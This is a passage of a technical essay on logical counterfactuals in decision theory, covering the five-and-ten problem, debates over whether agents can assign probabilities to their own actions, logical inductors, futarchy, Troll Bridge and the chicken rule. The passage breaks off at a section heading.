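Defiance is therefore a design choice, as with the chicken rule, which makes an agent take any action it has proved it will not take. Taylor mentions an extreme case in which an agent takes an action if and only if the probability of its doing so is exactly zero. The question "Is the probability exactly zero?" then has no correct answer, as in the liar paradox.

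An offer can also reward an agent for acting against its own prediction. Demski imagines one that pays $100 minus the probability, in dollars, that the agent gave to the action it takes. If it gives action A a probability of 0.7 and action B a probability of 0.3, A pays $99.30 and B pays $99.70, so an agent that wants money takes B. It cannot settle on a confident prediction, because the action it considers most likely always pays the least. Most decisions, including the choice between the two bills, come with no such offer.

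### Levi's bet

Philosophers have a separate debate about whether people can predict their own choices while they are making them. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of the claim that they cannot. According to the weak thesis, an agent choosing between options does not give any of them a probability of 0 or 1. According to the strong thesis, she gives them no probabilities at all. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn are the main defenders of the strong thesis.

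Levi's argument relies on a common way of measuring probabilities. If the most that someone would pay for a bet that returns $1 in case of rain is 70 cents, her probability of rain is 0.7. Now suppose that someone offers the program a bet that returns $1 if it takes the ten-dollar bill, at a price of p dollars, where p is at most 1. The program has four options, and they leave it with these amounts:

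| | Take the ten | Take the five |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the bet | 11 − p | 5 − p |
| Refuse the bet | 10 | 5 |

At any price below a dollar, the best option is to buy the bet and take the ten. At exactly a dollar, this option ties with refusing the bet and taking the ten. The program is therefore willing to pay up to a dollar for the bet. If betting prices measure probabilities, the program assigns probability 1 to taking the ten and 0 to taking the five.

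Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, combines this result with the weak thesis. An agent who is certain that she will not take an action no longer has it as an option. The program's only option is therefore the ten-dollar bill, not the five. The same happens in every choice between a better and a worse option, so the principles of rational choice have nothing to exclude. Levi sees no contradiction in this, but it would make the principles useless. To avoid this, a deliberating agent must not assign probabilities to her options.

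The first half of this reasoning alone threatens the argument from uncertainty. If Levi is right about what the betting prices show, every inferior action has probability zero, so the ratio is undefined for every action that the agent has to compare with the best one.

Spohn argued in 1977 that the prices of bets on an agent's own actions do not measure anything. The odds normally determine whether a bet is attractive, but for these bets only the net gain matters. In Rabinowicz's example, an action needs a bonus of more than 4 to become the agent's best option. A bet on it that costs 10 and returns 15 adds 5, so it is worth taking. A bet that costs 4 and returns 6 has the same odds but adds only 2, so it is not. Spohn also argued that probabilities for actions have no use in a decision, because the agent chooses the action she likes most, however probable it is. The two bills illustrate this,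 since the program's probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 canceled out of its estimates.

### Replies to Levi and Spohn

Rabinowicz objects that an agent who would buy the bet and take the ten together might not buy the bet on its own. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but she won't accelerate if she doubts that she will change lanes. Levi replies that the agent has no reason for such doubts, because if buying the bet and taking the ten is one of her options, she can be sure that choosing it will bring about both.

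Another of Rabinowicz's replies is more convincing. Offering an agent a bet on an action gives the agent a new reason to take that action, so the offer changes the probability it was supposed to measure. Hájek gives the example of someone who falls asleep every night and is highly confident of doing so tonight. If falling asleep would win a million dollars, this person would become much less confident. It is sensible to conclude that the probability exists but bets measure it poorly. The philosopher James Joyce similarly concludes that the trouble with bets does not show that probabilities for actions are incoherent, "only that they are difficult to measure" (quoted in Liu and Price 2019, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*).

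Hájek also finds a gap in Levi's reasoning that is especially important for bounded agents. An agent may be certain that she will choose rationally without yet knowing which option is rational. Until she works this out, the worse options remain possible as far as she knows. An agent who saw the answer immediately would have nothing to deliberate about. The bounded agent's uncertainty about her own choice is logical uncertainty, and it supports step 1 better than the simulation and defiance arguments do.

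But it shows only that a deliberating agent can be uncertain, not that she must be. Hájek points out that an agent can learn the chance of her own choice, or an expert's probability for it, while she is still deliberating. In another of his cases, someone studies an agent's options, preferences and habits in detail, forms probabilities about what the agent will choose, and then discovers that she is the agent. It would be odd if this discovery made her probabilities vanish. A program could be in the same position if it read some source code, proved that the code outputs 10, and only then recognized the code as its own. It would know its action before it had compared the bills.

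Liu and Price think that much of this dispute is about words. They imagine an agent who carries a digital assistant that assigns probabilities to his possible actions. Whether these count as the agent's own probabilities depends on what one means by an agent. Similarly, Joyce treats an intention as involving a belief that makes itself true, while the tradition going back to Frank Ramsey does not count intentions as beliefs. But the argument from uncertainty requires settling whether the agent has such probabilities, because its ratio uses a probability for each action.

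### An agent without probabilities for its actions

If Levi and Spohn are right, a deliberating agent never becomes certain of her action, so step 1 holds. But she has no positive probability for it either, so step 2 fails and the ratio has no denominator. Rabinowicz, who credits the point to Spohn, notes that this would cause trouble for evidential decision theory. Levi agrees that the strong thesis rules out Richard Jeffrey's version, which assigns probabilities to actions as to everything else. It does not rule out theories that use only the probabilities of consequences given actions. So anyone who cites Levi and Spohn in support of step 1 has to give up the ratio that the rest of the argument relies on.

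Levi's own version of the weak thesis also does not support step 2. It requires only that the agent regard each option as a serious possibility, and a serious possibility can have probability zero. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads might not converge to one half, even though the probability of that is zero.

Joyce's work suggests another way to protect step 1. Under his evidential autonomy thesis, a rational agent who is deliberating may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do, because her decision will provide better evidence. Similarly, the program could perhaps ignore its proof that it will output 10.

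An agent can easily ignore a record of its past choices, but setting aside a proof of its output leaves the proof's premises in place. The program's code, its input and the laws of arithmetic still imply the output 10, and the program can derive it again. To treat 5 as a possible output, it has to suspend one of these premises while it deliberates. The problem of logical counterfactuals is deciding which premise to suspend and what else changes as a result.

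### Conditional probabilities without a ratio

A natural repair is to stop deriving conditional probabilities from ratios of unconditional ones. Ramsey thought it evident that someone can have a degree of belief in q given p without a definite degree of belief in p. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent may have probabilities for the consequences of each action but none for the actions themselves.

Such gaps can close unexpectedly. Suppose that a predictor has forecast which bill the program will take. The program gives a 90% probability to a forecast of "ten" if it takes the ten, and 10% if it takes the five. It also thinks that it is 90% likely to take the ten if the forecast is "ten", and 10% likely if the forecast is "five". Let a be the probability that it takes the ten, and f the probability that the forecast is "ten". Then

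a = 0.9f + 0.1(1 − f)

f = 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a)

and the only solution is a = f = 0.5. The program now has a probability for its action, although it started with conditional probabilities alone. Rabinowicz gives the general form of these equations. An agent who wants to keep the gap open must therefore leave some probabilities of actions given forecasts undefined.

Hájek has long argued that conditional probability is more basic than unconditional probability. The probability of an action given that same action should be 1, even if the action has no probability of its own and the ratio usually used to define conditional probability has no value. Some axiom systems, including Karl Popper's, treat conditional probability as basic and allow an agent to condition on some events that have probability zero.

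These axioms put very little constraint on the answer. Ordinary and conditional probabilities are related by the rule

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

If A is "I output 5" and has probability zero, the rule for conditional probability becomes 0 = 0 × x, which holds for any x. Given that it outputs 5, the program may assign probability 1 to receiving five dollars or probability 1 to receiving nothing. Either assignment is compatible with its certainty that it will output 10.

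Taylor describes how this freedom could mislead an agent that reasons by proofs. The agent might prove that P(A and B) equals some number c times P(A), and conclude that c is the probability of B given A. If P(A) is zero, c is meaningless. But proving that P(A) is zero may be much harder than proving the equation, so the agent may not find out.

The program has a further difficulty because its outputting 5 is logically impossible. Under Popper's axioms, everything has probability 1 given a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues adopted the same convention for the limiting prices of logical inductors. If the program treats its code and arithmetic as part of logic, "I output 5" is a contradiction, and conditioning on it is useless. To get a useful value, the program has to treat the output 5 as possible, and it needs some account of what else would be true if it output 5.

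### Approaching zero

The other main repair approaches probability zero through small positive probabilities. It came out of a debate about evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). *EDT vs CDT 2: Conditioning on the impossible* (Christiano, 2018) takes up an important argument for CDT that an earlier post defending EDT had omitted. Taylor's proposal began as a comment on Christiano's post. Taylor grants there that CDT also has trouble with such cases, because supposing that a deterministic agent acts differently means supposing a violation of physical law, which could have other important consequences. But CDT at least always gives a defined answer.

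Taylor's proposal aims to give EDT a defined answer as well. If an agent that was certain it would choose the five-dollar bill instead assigns a small probability ε to taking the ten, its probability of receiving ten dollars given that it takes the ten is ε/ε = 1, however small ε is. The ratio is undefined only when ε is exactly zero, so Taylor assigns it the limit as ε approaches zero.

In the full construction, the agent consults an oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about conditional probabilities. The agent asks which action gives it the better chance of winning and takes it. The oracle's answers can be random, so there is a probability distribution over possible oracles, and the answers must be accurate about that same distribution. This requirement replaces the endless self-simulation with a self-consistent solution. An oracle can give any answer about an action of probability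 zero and still be accurate, so Taylor accepts only distributions that are limits of accurate answers about "fully mixed" distributions, which give every possible oracle some probability. Taylor proves that such a distribution always exists and that the agent takes the ten dollars under any of them.

Taylor later found a serious problem with decisions that involve more than one stage. Suppose a first agent can stop, for a utility of 0, or pass control to a second agent, which can choose Low, for a utility of 1/2, or High, for a utility of 1. The first should pass and the second should choose High. But there is a stable solution in which the first always passes and the second always chooses Low, because the second agent expects that if it chose High, the first would have stopped, even though stopping has probability zero.

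The following numbers, chosen for illustration, show how this can happen. Both sequences of distributions approach the same end point, at which the first agent certainly passes and the second certainly chooses Low:

| Case | Utility | Sequence 1 | Sequence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, then High | 1 | ε² | ε |
| Stop, with the second agent set to choose High | 0 | ε | ε² |
| Stop, with the second agent set to choose Low | 0 | ε² | ε² |
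| Pass, then Low | 1/2 | The rest | The rest |

In Sequence 1, the conditional expected utility of High is ε² / (ε + ε²), which is about 0.01 when ε is 0.01 and approaches 0 as ε approaches 0. In Sequence 2, it is ε / (ε + ε²), which is about 0.99 when ε is 0.01 and approaches 1. The value of Low approaches 1/2 in both. The second agent therefore prefers Low if its estimates come from Sequence 1 and High if they come from Sequence 2, even though the two sequences converge to the same beliefs about what will actually happen.

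High is really worth 1, because the second agent chooses only if the first has already passed. To get this answer from a limit, the sequence must hold the first agent's decision fixed when the second agent's choice changes. With the two bills, all of Taylor's sequences give the right answer, but only because they keep the payment rule fixed and vary the output. If a sequence also allowed for a different payment rule, and made that rule much more likely in the rare cases where the program outputs 5, the limit could assign the five-dollar bill any value.

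Experience cannot correct a bad choice of sequence. An agent that keeps taking an action can compare its estimate with the results, but Demski points out that it cannot do this for an action it never takes, and that nobody can exploit its odd beliefs through bets that depend on that action, because those bets never take effect. Demski accepts that Taylor's limits can define an agent's conditional beliefs about such actions, but asks for an argument that its counterfactual beliefs must equal them.

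## Why a positive probability does not make the estimate right

If steps 1 and 2 of the argument from uncertainty hold, every action has a positive probability and a definite conditional expected utility. Step 3 is the claim that this expected utility is the right value to choose by. Unreliable hardware easily makes the first two steps true, since a fault could produce any output, but it also provides the simplest counterexample to the third.

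### Going right by accident

Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two actions and will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. If it takes the better action, it is probably damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset. That expense counts against the better action, so evidential reasoning may recommend the worse one. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent nearly always takes the left path. A cosmic ray could make it go right, but the same damage would make it insane, with many other bad consequences.

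Suppose that the left path pays 5. The right path pays 10 to a sound agent and −100 to a damaged one. The agent gives probability 0.000001 to going right deliberately and 0.0001 to going right because of damage. Then:

P(right) = 0.000001 + 0.0001 = 0.000101

P(damaged | right) = 0.0001 / 0.000101 ≈ 0.99

EU(right) ≈ 0.0099 × 10 + 0.9901 × (−100) ≈ −98.9

The left path is worth 5, so the agent goes left. Yet a sound agent that went right would receive 10.

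Every quantity in this calculation is defined, and every probability in it may be accurate. Over ten million such decisions, the agent should expect to go right about 1,010 times, about 1,000 of them because of damage, with an average payoff of about −98.9 when it does. Its experience would therefore match the estimate and give it no reason to correct it. The estimate is a good forecast of what happens when this agent goes right. But it comes almost entirely from cases in which a cosmic ray caused the agent to go right, and the agent wants to know what would happen if it chose to go right itself.

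With the two bills, the agent's probabilities for its own actions canceled out. Here they do not. If d is the probability that the agent goes right deliberately, then

EU(right) = (10d − 0.01) / (d + 0.0001)

which is above 5 only if d is above 0.0021. An agent that starts below this figure goes left, and so it was correct to think that it would hardly ever go right on purpose. An agent that starts with d = 0.9 values the right path at about 9.99 and goes right, so its expectation was correct too. The two agents face the same paths and the same payoffs, and they differ only in what they already expected themselves to do. Demski and Garrabrant's verdict on the first agent is that if this reasoning is itself the reason it always goes left, it has gone wrong.

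Checking its circuits corrects the agent's estimate only if the agent already gives deliberate right turns a positive probability. If it finds the circuits sound, it can rule out right turns caused by damage, and the estimate rises to 10. But the possibility of damage had also kept the ratio defined, though by including cases that don't show what a deliberate right turn would lead to. Without those cases, the ratio depends entirely on the 0.000001 probability of a deliberate right turn. If the agent had set that probability to zero, the ratio would be 0/0 again.

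The same problem can arise from logical uncertainty, so a defender can't dismiss the cosmic ray example just because a cosmic ray is an ordinary physical event. An agent may be unsure what its program outputs and suspect that the program contains a bug. If the program has the bug in most of the possibilities where it outputs "right", then "right" will look bad for the same reason as before.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the real problem with evidential reasoning is irrelevant correlations, not undefined probabilities. Conditioning on an action brings in correlations with whatever could in fact cause the agent to take it, and these have no bearing on what would happen if the agent chose it. Soares and Fallenstein mention that a designer could make the agent uncertain about its action, but they consider this an unsatisfactory remedy.

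### A spurious proof inside a doubt

Uncertainty about the situation does not necessarily help either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is only 95% certain it faces a five-and-ten problem can still have the usual trouble within that 95%.

To see how, take an agent that works out the results of its actions by proof, as in the strict version of the problem, and then averages over the situations it might be in. With probability 0.95, it is in the five-and-ten problem. With probability 0.05, it is somewhere else, where it simply knows that the five is worth 5 and the ten is worth 10. Suppose that it finds a proof of the spurious sentence for the first situation, "if I output 5 I get 5, and if I output 10 I get 0". Its estimates are then:

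EU(5) = 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 5 = 5

EU(10) = 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5

A small doubt about the set-up raises the agent's estimate for taking the ten from 0 to 0.5, but the agent would take the ten only if it gave the other situation a probability of more than one half. It therefore still outputs 5, which makes the spurious sentence true, so Löb's theorem again yields a proof of it.

### Bets that nobody has to settle

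These agents either had unlucky hardware faults or relied on proofs. A logical inductor has neither problem and learns from results, but Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows that it may still not learn that ten is more than five.

The construction uses a separate agent for each day n. The agent A_n outputs 5 or 10, and its utility is its output divided by 10:

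U_n = A_n / 10

So the five is worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1. The agent consults the day's market prices and follows this rule:

A_n = 5 if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10)

A_n = 10 otherwise

Here E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) is the average utility that the day's prices imply, given that the agent outputs 5. The program implements the argument from uncertainty. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor with which A_n settles on 5 as n grows, rather than on 10 as one would hope to prove.

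The trick depends on conditional contracts, which are bets that are void if their condition is false. A trader can build one out of ordinary shares. To bet on B given A at price p, it buys one share of "A and B" and sells p shares of "A". This costs nothing upfront when the market prices satisfy P(A and B) = p × P(A), because the sale pays for the purchase. If A is false, both kinds of share are worthless and the trader neither wins nor loses. If A is true, the trader gains 1 − p when B is true and loses p when B is false.

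Now suppose that one trader starts with most of the money in the market.

1. Each day, this trader spends all its wealth on conditional contracts that hold E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) at about 0.5 and E_n(U_n | A_n = 10) at about 0.
2. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and outputs 5.
3. The trader's bets about the five were accurate, so it loses nothing on them.
4. Its bets about the ten were badly wrong, but the agent did not output 10, so they are void.
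5. The trader still has all its money and does the same the next day.

Other traders can see that the ten is absurdly cheap, and they may buy as many contracts on it as they can afford. Their contracts are void as well, so they never earn the money they would need to move the price. Yet the market meets the logical induction criterion, because nobody can exploit a price if no bet at that price is ever settled. (Garrabrant assumes that the values of A_n and U_n are known by the next day. If they take longer to compute, the trader can use the same trick on a suitable subsequence of days.)

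Garrabrant calls this obstacle "untaken actions are not observable" and regards spurious proofs as another form of it. The construction shows that the criterion alone does not guarantee a sensible estimate for an action that the agent never takes. It does not show that a typical logical inductor would behave as the constructed one does. In a reply to the post, the researcher Sam Eisenstat explained that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyze precisely, so people often consider a worst case instead, such as a rich and hostile trader. Eisenstat expects problems found in this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but calls this a difficult question.

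Another reader proposed a repair that amounts to enforcing step 2. Before each decision, the designer would give traders who bet on every possible action enough money to keep the market's probability for each action at or above ε. Eisenstat answered that this would not work, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent outputs 10, whatever probability the market assigns to that output. Suppose the market prices "A_n = 10" at 0.1 and "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" at 0.001. The probability of getting the full utility given the output 10 is then 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01, which is wrong by a factor of a hundred even though the denominator is well above zero.

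### How far proofs can help

The market's prices in this example do not reflect the fact that if A_n is 10 then U_n is 1, which can be proved from the definition of U_n in a few lines. Eisenstat pointed out that the agent would take the ten if the logical inductor also gave probability 1 to anything already proved and kept its prices propositionally consistent, which means that they fit the rules for "and", "or" and "not" every day and not only in the long run.

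Once the market has the proof, "A_n = 10 and U_n is not 1" has a price of zero. "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" must then have the same price as "A_n = 10", so their ratio is 1, however much the rich trader spends. The conditional estimate is therefore right, provided that the output 10 has a positive probability.

This solves Garrabrant's example because the example is simple. Eisenstat was interested in problems where the agent cannot prove, with the computing power it has, what utility an action leads to. For example, an agent might have to choose between a five-dollar bill and a sealed box whose contents depend on a calculation too long to finish in time, so it cannot prove what is in the box before it decides. The agent could generalize from earlier boxes, but only if it has opened some. If it has always taken the bill, the rich trader can hold the price of the box at any level.

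According to a further reply, an agent with a halting oracle needs no special device to solve the five-and-ten problem, as earlier work on updateless decision theory had found. On this view, the problem comes from the bounded approximation, not from the ideal it approximates. Eisenstat would like to extend more of those results to agents that learn by induction, but suspects this will take new ideas. Either way, the reply does little to help the argument from uncertainty, because that argument was supposed to show that being bounded is an advantage.

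### Markets that make decisions

People who want to use conditional contracts for real-world decisions have had a similar dispute. Under futarchy, a form of governance that the economist Robin Hanson proposed, an organization lets traders bet on the results of each option and then picks the option with the better price. A company might run two markets on its future share price, one in which all bets are refunded if the board does not fire the chief executive, and another in which they are refunded if it does.

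The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2025), in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that such prices show what a decision is evidence for, while the board needs to know what it would cause. Suppose traders think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but have heard a rumor that the chair of the board hates the present one and might wreck the company out of spite. A dismissal would make the rumor more believable, so the shares may trade lower given a dismissal, even though the dismissal itself would raise their value. The chair's rumored grudge affects the price in the same way that the cosmic ray affected the agent's estimate.

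Dynomight argues that the gap remains even if the organizers promise to do whatever the market favors. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The organizers will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay a dollar per contract if it lands heads, and refund all bets on the other coin. A trader who expects others to find out how B lands should pay more for B than for A. If B always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund, so the contract mostly counts when B always lands heads. Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders, who were to learn how B lands a day before the market closed. They bid B well above A, although A was more likely to land heads.

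Some readers replied that a trader cannot reason like this if their own bid causes coin B to be flipped. For that trader, the flip is no sign that anyone has discovered anything, so B is worth 59 cents. The prices of unlikely options may then be wrong while the best option still ranks first. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the prices are biased in the coin cases but attributes the bias to new information arriving after traders set a price and before someone decides. Hanson suggests announcing decisions just before making them, letting people with inside information trade, and, where the timing is uncertain, holding a new market at each possible moment with "wait" as one of the options.

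*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a later essay, argues that these remedies are not enough. Its example is a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars, which would slightly reduce national welfare. If traders believe the market would approve such a project only when the economy is strong, they will treat approval as a sign of a strong economy. They will then expect higher welfare given approval than given rejection, so the market will approve the bull. This can happen even if no new information arrives between the price and the decision, because the correlation comes from what the traders already know separately.

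One of Dynomight's readers noticed the resemblance to Garrabrant's problem, since a logical inductor is itself a kind of prediction market. But what a flip would reveal distorts the price of coin B, while the price of the untaken ten is wrong because nothing ever tests it. Manipulation can be a problem in both settings. According to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), Othman and Sandholm showed that in certain decision markets a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by getting a worse option selected. Garrabrant's rich trader can go on forever without making a profit, as long as it does not lose money.

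### Troll Bridge

Eisenstat's repair worked by making the agent respect proofs. In Troll Bridge, a decision problem that Eisenstat also devised, an agent can respect proofs and remain unsure of its own action, yet still reach an absurd estimate.

An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely has a utility of 10, and going through the stream instead has a utility of 0. A troll will blow up the bridge with the agent on it, for a utility of −10, if and only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the first version, the dumb reason is unsound logic, so the troll blows up the bridge if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Hardly anyone believes it is inconsistent, so the bridge is safe. The agent crosses if Peano arithmetic proves that crossing yields 10, and otherwise takes the stream.

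Let D, for disaster, be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the utility is −10". The following argument shows that D is provable.

1. Suppose that D is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if Peano arithmetic proves that crossing yields 10.
3. Peano arithmetic then proves that crossing yields both 10 and −10. It therefore proves that the agent does not cross.
4. But the agent does cross, and Peano arithmetic can confirm this by checking the proof that the agent acted on.
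5. So Peano arithmetic proves a contradiction. It is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
6. Hence, if D is provable, D is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this, because steps 1 to 5 use only the code of the agent and the troll.
7. By Löb's theorem, D is provable.

This agent's decision to take the stream is not wrong. It acts only on proofs, and it could never have proved that the bridge was safe, because a consistent Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. But its belief about the bridge looks wrong. It should be unsure what would happen if it crossed. Instead, it has proved that the bridge would blow up, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

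*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an abstract version of the problem, without a bridge or a troll. One action yields 5, and the other yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. The post presents this as a counterexample to a conjecture of Garrabrant's that connected the true consequences of a supposition to the lengths of proofs. It argues that we should trust the intuition that the bad result is not a real consequence of the action, rather than assume that our intuitions are unreliable in such an unusual case.

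### Troll Bridge with probabilities

An agent that can weigh risks ought to do better, since it can consider the bridge probably safe and cross. The second version gives the agent probabilities that respect logic, so that it assigns 1 to whatever Peano arithmetic proves and 0 to whatever it refutes. The agent follows three rules in order:

- If the probability of crossing is 0, cross.
- If the probability of not crossing is 0, do not cross.
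- Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expected utility, and do not cross if there is a tie.

The first two rules are a form of the chicken rule, and they keep the agent from relying on an undefined estimate. Crossing for a dumb reason now means crossing because of the first rule, and the troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent does that.

The argument now runs as follows.

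1. Suppose that D is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent gives D probability 1. If it also gives crossing a positive probability, its conditional expected utility for crossing is −10.
3. Not crossing is worth 0, so an agent with that estimate would not cross.
4. Since this agent does cross, it must have given crossing a probability of 0, and the first rule made it cross.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
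6. So if D is provable, D is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it proves D.

The agent gives D probability 1, values crossing at −10, and takes the stream.

The agent's uncertainty about its own action does not help. Suppose it gives crossing a probability of 0.3. Crossing and surviving would contradict D, so that combination gets probability 0, and all 0.3 goes to crossing and blowing up. The probability of disaster given crossing is then 0.3 / 0.3 = 1. If the agent had given crossing a probability of 0.01 or 0.9, the ratio would still be 1. The probabilities cancel as they did with the two bills, but in that example the resulting estimate was correct.

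Caution does not explain the agent's refusal to cross, because it would refuse even if the explosion had a utility of −0.000001. Someone who weighed a probability q of that explosion against the utility of 10 for a safe crossing would cross whenever q was below about 0.9999999. The agent does not weigh the outcomes this way, because the proof has already set q to 1. If an agent that gave crossing a probability of 0.3 walked across, the troll would leave it alone, so D is true only because the agent stays off the bridge.

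### Attempts to excuse the agent

The agent does not cross when there is a tie, but changing that rule does not seem to avoid the result in general. If the agent crosses in a tie instead, the argument fails for the original troll but works for one that also counts a tie as a dumb reason. Whatever default the designer picks, it seems possible to describe a troll that punishes crossing by default.

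The agent does not need to know every logical truth either, only to accept the proofs it finds and eventually find this one. In a repeated version with a logical inductor, where the troll also punishes crossings made as random experiments, the agent may cross safely for a long time and collect 10 each time. Once it finds the proof, it stops crossing, because its long record of safe crossings does not outweigh a proof.

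A more serious defense is that the reasoning is correct. Someone who knew the agent's code and the proof of D, and who then saw the agent step onto the bridge, would be right to expect an explosion, because the step would be evidence that something had gone wrong inside the agent. But this justifies D only as a forecast. The agent is using the forecast to decide whether to cross, even though the forecast is true only because of how the agent decides.

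A chess player can make the same mistake. Suppose a player can force checkmate in four moves by moving the queen into danger, but reasons, "Only weak players move their queen into danger. A weak player would bungle the next four moves. So if I make this move, I will bungle the mate." Rejecting the move for this reason is circular. Whether the move is foolish depends on what it leads to, and the player has worked out what it leads to by assuming that it is foolish. A player could reasonably doubt their skill because of earlier blunders, or distrust queen sacrifices in general. The mistake is to expect worse play from themselves only in the imagined case where they make the move.

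The defense is most plausible for the first agent, which can act only on proofs and cannot take calculated risks. It is much weaker for the second agent, which had no prior reason to think that crossing was dumb. Even a strong suspicion would not have justified certainty.

### What a solution would have to do

The argument against the probabilistic agent relies on step 3, where a proof that crossing is disastrous makes the agent stay. If the agent's estimate for crossing could remain at 10 even assuming that D is provable, then under that assumption the agent could still cross for a good reason, and the troll would spare it. The provability of D would no longer imply that D is true, so Löb's theorem would not apply. The agent would never find a proof of D and could cross.

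An agent that gives probability 1 to "if I cross, the utility is −10" and a positive probability to crossing must expect −10 given that it crosses. A solution therefore needs an estimate that the agent does not calculate by adding "I cross" to everything else it believes. This estimate may well equal the conditional one in situations the agent actually meets, but the two must be able to differ in hypothetical situations.

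Making the agent worse at logic would be the wrong way to get this result. An agent that takes proofs less seriously may happen to avoid the argument, but then any improvement in its reasoning could make its decisions worse. An agent that decides not to think about the bridge for too long has the same problem. More thought is usually useful, so the agent would need a reason to stop, and if that reason is the proof of D, it has already found the proof.

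Another idea is for the agent to work out what crossing would lead to by evaluating a substitute, a program like itself except that it always outputs "cross" in this one situation. Because the substitute's output is fixed, the fact that it crosses does not imply that it proved anything. This method gives the right values in the two-bills example. In the second version of Troll Bridge, the substitute crosses for a reason other than the first rule, so the bridge stays up unless the troll also considers a fixed instruction a dumb reason.

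Replacing the agent with a substitute that has a fixed output is itself an account of logical counterfactuals. It is the kind of intervention that causal decision theory uses, and it has the same weakness when others can read the agent's code. Suppose two programs that can read each other's code play a prisoner's dilemma, and the second cooperates only if its cooperation makes the first cooperate. Against a substitute, its cooperation cannot change the output, so it defects. The first program therefore expects defection whichever substitute it considers, and it defects too, although the two could have cooperated.

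The designer also cannot delete the rule that the troll exploits. Without it, the agent may become certain that it will not cross, which makes its estimate for crossing 0/0, or it may accept the kind of spurious proof that leads an agent to take the five dollars. Such proofs can arise without a troll, and they are a much more common danger than Troll Bridge.

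## Keeping the agent uncertain by design

Troll Bridge depends on a rule that makes an agent take any action it is certain it won't take. Designers add such rules to make steps 1 and 2 of the argument from uncertainty true, because an agent that follows one cannot be both certain about its own action and correct. Having the agent occasionally act at random has a similar effect and also produces evidence about actions it would otherwise never try. Both methods solve the simple five-and-ten problem, but they work less well when something in the world responds to what the agent is likely to do.

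### Playing chicken

Vladimir Nesov formulated the proof-based version of the chicken rule in 2011. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* applies it to an agent that can ask an oracle whether a formal theory S, such as Peano arithmetic, proves a given sentence. The agent follows three steps:

1. If S proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a utility u such that S proves "if the agent takes this action, the utility is u".
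3. Take the action with the highest utility found.

If S proves only truths, the agent never acts on step 1. If S proved that the agent does not output 10, the agent would output 10, and S would have proved a falsehood. So S never proves which action the agent avoids, even though the agent does avoid one.

S cannot prove that the agent does not output 10, and this blocks the spurious proof in the strict five-and-ten problem. The payment rule alone allows S to prove that outputting 10 earns ten dollars. If S could also prove that outputting 10 earns nothing, the two results together would prove that the agent does not output 10. The agent therefore finds only the true values and takes the ten.

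If S is consistent, it cannot prove that the agent does not take the first action the agent checks. If it did, S could also prove that this proof exists and deduce from the agent's code that the agent does take the action, which is a contradiction. For later actions, this argument needs more than the consistency of S.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, showed that one class of simple agents needs the rule. For each action, these agents test the possible utilities in a known order and keep the first one that S proves. If S proves that the agent avoids an action, S also proves every utility for that action, so the agent keeps whichever it tests first. An agent that first tests 0 for the ten-dollar bill and 5 for the five-dollar bill takes the five. If it instead first tests an impossibly high utility for every action, a proof that it avoids an action makes that action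 look best, as under the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen proved that only an order that starts at or above the highest possible utility guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs are. Proof-based updateless decision theory likewise starts with the best outcome and searches downward.

Benson-Tilsen still found the rule unappealing, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could rewrite its code. A comment on the 2018 post *Musings on Exploration* suggests that the agent might keep the rule, even though it never has to use the response the rule prescribes. The agent could see that without the rule it would lose its ability to reason about its other actions.

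In the discussion of *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), Garrabrant pointed out that the rule also assumes an ideal prover, one that proves everything that follows from what it has already proved. A bounded search might fail to prove "I take the five" but still prove "I take the five and 1 + 1 = 2", and a spurious argument could use the second sentence instead.

A reader of that post proposed a simpler design, in which the agent always treats both outputs as possible and looks for a proof of how its utility depends on p, its probability of taking the ten. In Garrabrant's counterexample, the agent has a twin with the same code, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Because identical programs choose alike, one can prove that the expected utility is 5 + 5p. But Löb's theorem can also yield a proof that the twin takes the five, which makes the expected utility 5 −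 5p. If the agent defaults to the five when it finds conflicting formulas, both twins take the five, and the proof about the twin is correct. So even though the agent ignores proofs about its own action, a proof about its twin can still lead it to take the five. The reader replied that nobody can prove the twins choose alike if each has its own small chance of deviating.

### Acting at random

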